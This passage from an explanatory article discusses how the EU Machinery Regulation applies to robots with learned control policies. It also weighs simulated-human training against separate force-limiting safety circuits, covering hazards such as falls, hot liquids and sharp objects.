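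Simulation could still help engineers decide what to measure. A robot arm can hit someone in thousands of positions, and engineers have time to test only a few. A simulator could identify the positions where the robot moves fastest or a person is most likely to be in the way, and engineers could then test those with an instrument.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

ISO standards are voluntary, but manufacturers who sell robots in the European Union must also comply with its laws. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date confirmed in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

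Manufacturers can often show compliance with EU law by following a standard that the EU has officially cited for that purpose. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the Slovak edition of the industrial robot standard, links its requirements to the old directive, so manufacturers can't assume that following it will be enough under the new law.

The regulation has special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

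- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Safety software must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

The manufacturer also has to set the limits of the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning.

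Some learned systems also need an assessment by an outside body. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that must have one. Two concern machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that stopped learning before the robot was sold.

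If a learned policy decides where an arm goes and a conventional circuit stops the arm near people, the circuit performs the safety function. The policy alone would then apparently not put the robot in either of these two categories, which gives manufacturers a legal reason to keep the policy and the circuit separate.

Manufacturers' risk assessments must still cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Reaching out to catch a falling robot seems to qualify. Simulated people could help manufacturers find such behaviour, although the regulation doesn't require manufacturers to use them.

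It is less clear whether simulation counts as evidence. The technical file must contain the results of calculations, tests, inspections and examinations. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it must also describe the development, testing and validation processes where appropriate. The European Union's list does not mention simulation, so a manufacturer could presumably include simulated results. But simulated results can't replace the machine in type examination, one of the routes to approval, because the outside body examines a real specimen as well as the documents.

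*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, exempted machinery from most of the direct requirements of the EU's AI Act. In return, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements include rules on the quality of training data, so the additions could eventually affect how closely simulated people must resemble real ones.

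Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticizes this change, arguing that AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards once did and that workers could die if it fails. Whether workers end up with less protection depends largely on what the Commission adds.

### Does a limiter make training with people unnecessary?

Suppose a separate safety circuit overrides a robot's policy, slowing or stopping the robot whenever it comes too close to a person or pushes too hard. If the limits are right, the policy can't injure anyone by hitting them. Training it with simulated people might make it more polite or efficient, but would seem to add nothing to safety.

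This is largely correct for a factory arm that moves blunt, cool objects. The arm doesn't need to predict what a worker will do, and engineers can test the circuit without a simulated person. IBF Solutions notes that arms with limited force usually work without safety fences.

The argument is weaker for robots that walk, carry things or support people, because they can cause harm without exceeding a limit on speed or force.

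- **A fall.** An object that drops from 1.2 m lands at almost 5 m/s, about eight times the speed limit in the chest example. Cutting a humanoid's power to stop it can cause the fall.
- **A hot drink.** A robot can pour coffee over someone slowly and without touching them.
- **A sharp object.** A knife can cut at a force that would be harmless from a padded arm.
- **Help withheld.** A robot that stops while helping someone to stand may leave them without support.

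The regulation has separate requirements for overturning, falling objects, sharp edges and extreme temperatures, so a manufacturer can't satisfy it by limiting force alone.

A limiter can also change a robot's behaviour in ways that its policy's training did not cover, as Aljalbout and colleagues warned. Engineers can reduce this problem by including the limiter in the simulation. They also have a practical reason to train with people. A robot that keeps triggering its limiter gets little done, and its owner may be tempted to switch the limiter off, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic braking.

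But training with simulated people may not prevent the hazards on this list. A simulated person doesn't get burned, and a robot isn't penalized for spilling coffee unless its reward function counts spills. Fixed precautions, such as a lid on the cup or a ban on carrying knives near people, may work better for some of these hazards.

Unlike training, the limiter also works when the human model is wrong. If 2% of real encounters involve behaviour that the simulated people never show, nobody knows what the policy will do in them. The limiter will still limit the force, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the person will do. It does rely on assumptions about the person's speed and the stiffness and mass of their body, but engineers can measure these much more easily than the ways someone might react to a robot.

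It therefore makes sense to rely first on the limiter to prevent impact injuries, and to treat any protection from training as extra. The limiter is also easier to test. An engineer can replace the policy with the most dangerous commands the robot could receive, then measure the force when the arm hits a sensor. If the force stays within the limit, a policy that gives milder commands should stay within it too, however it was trained.
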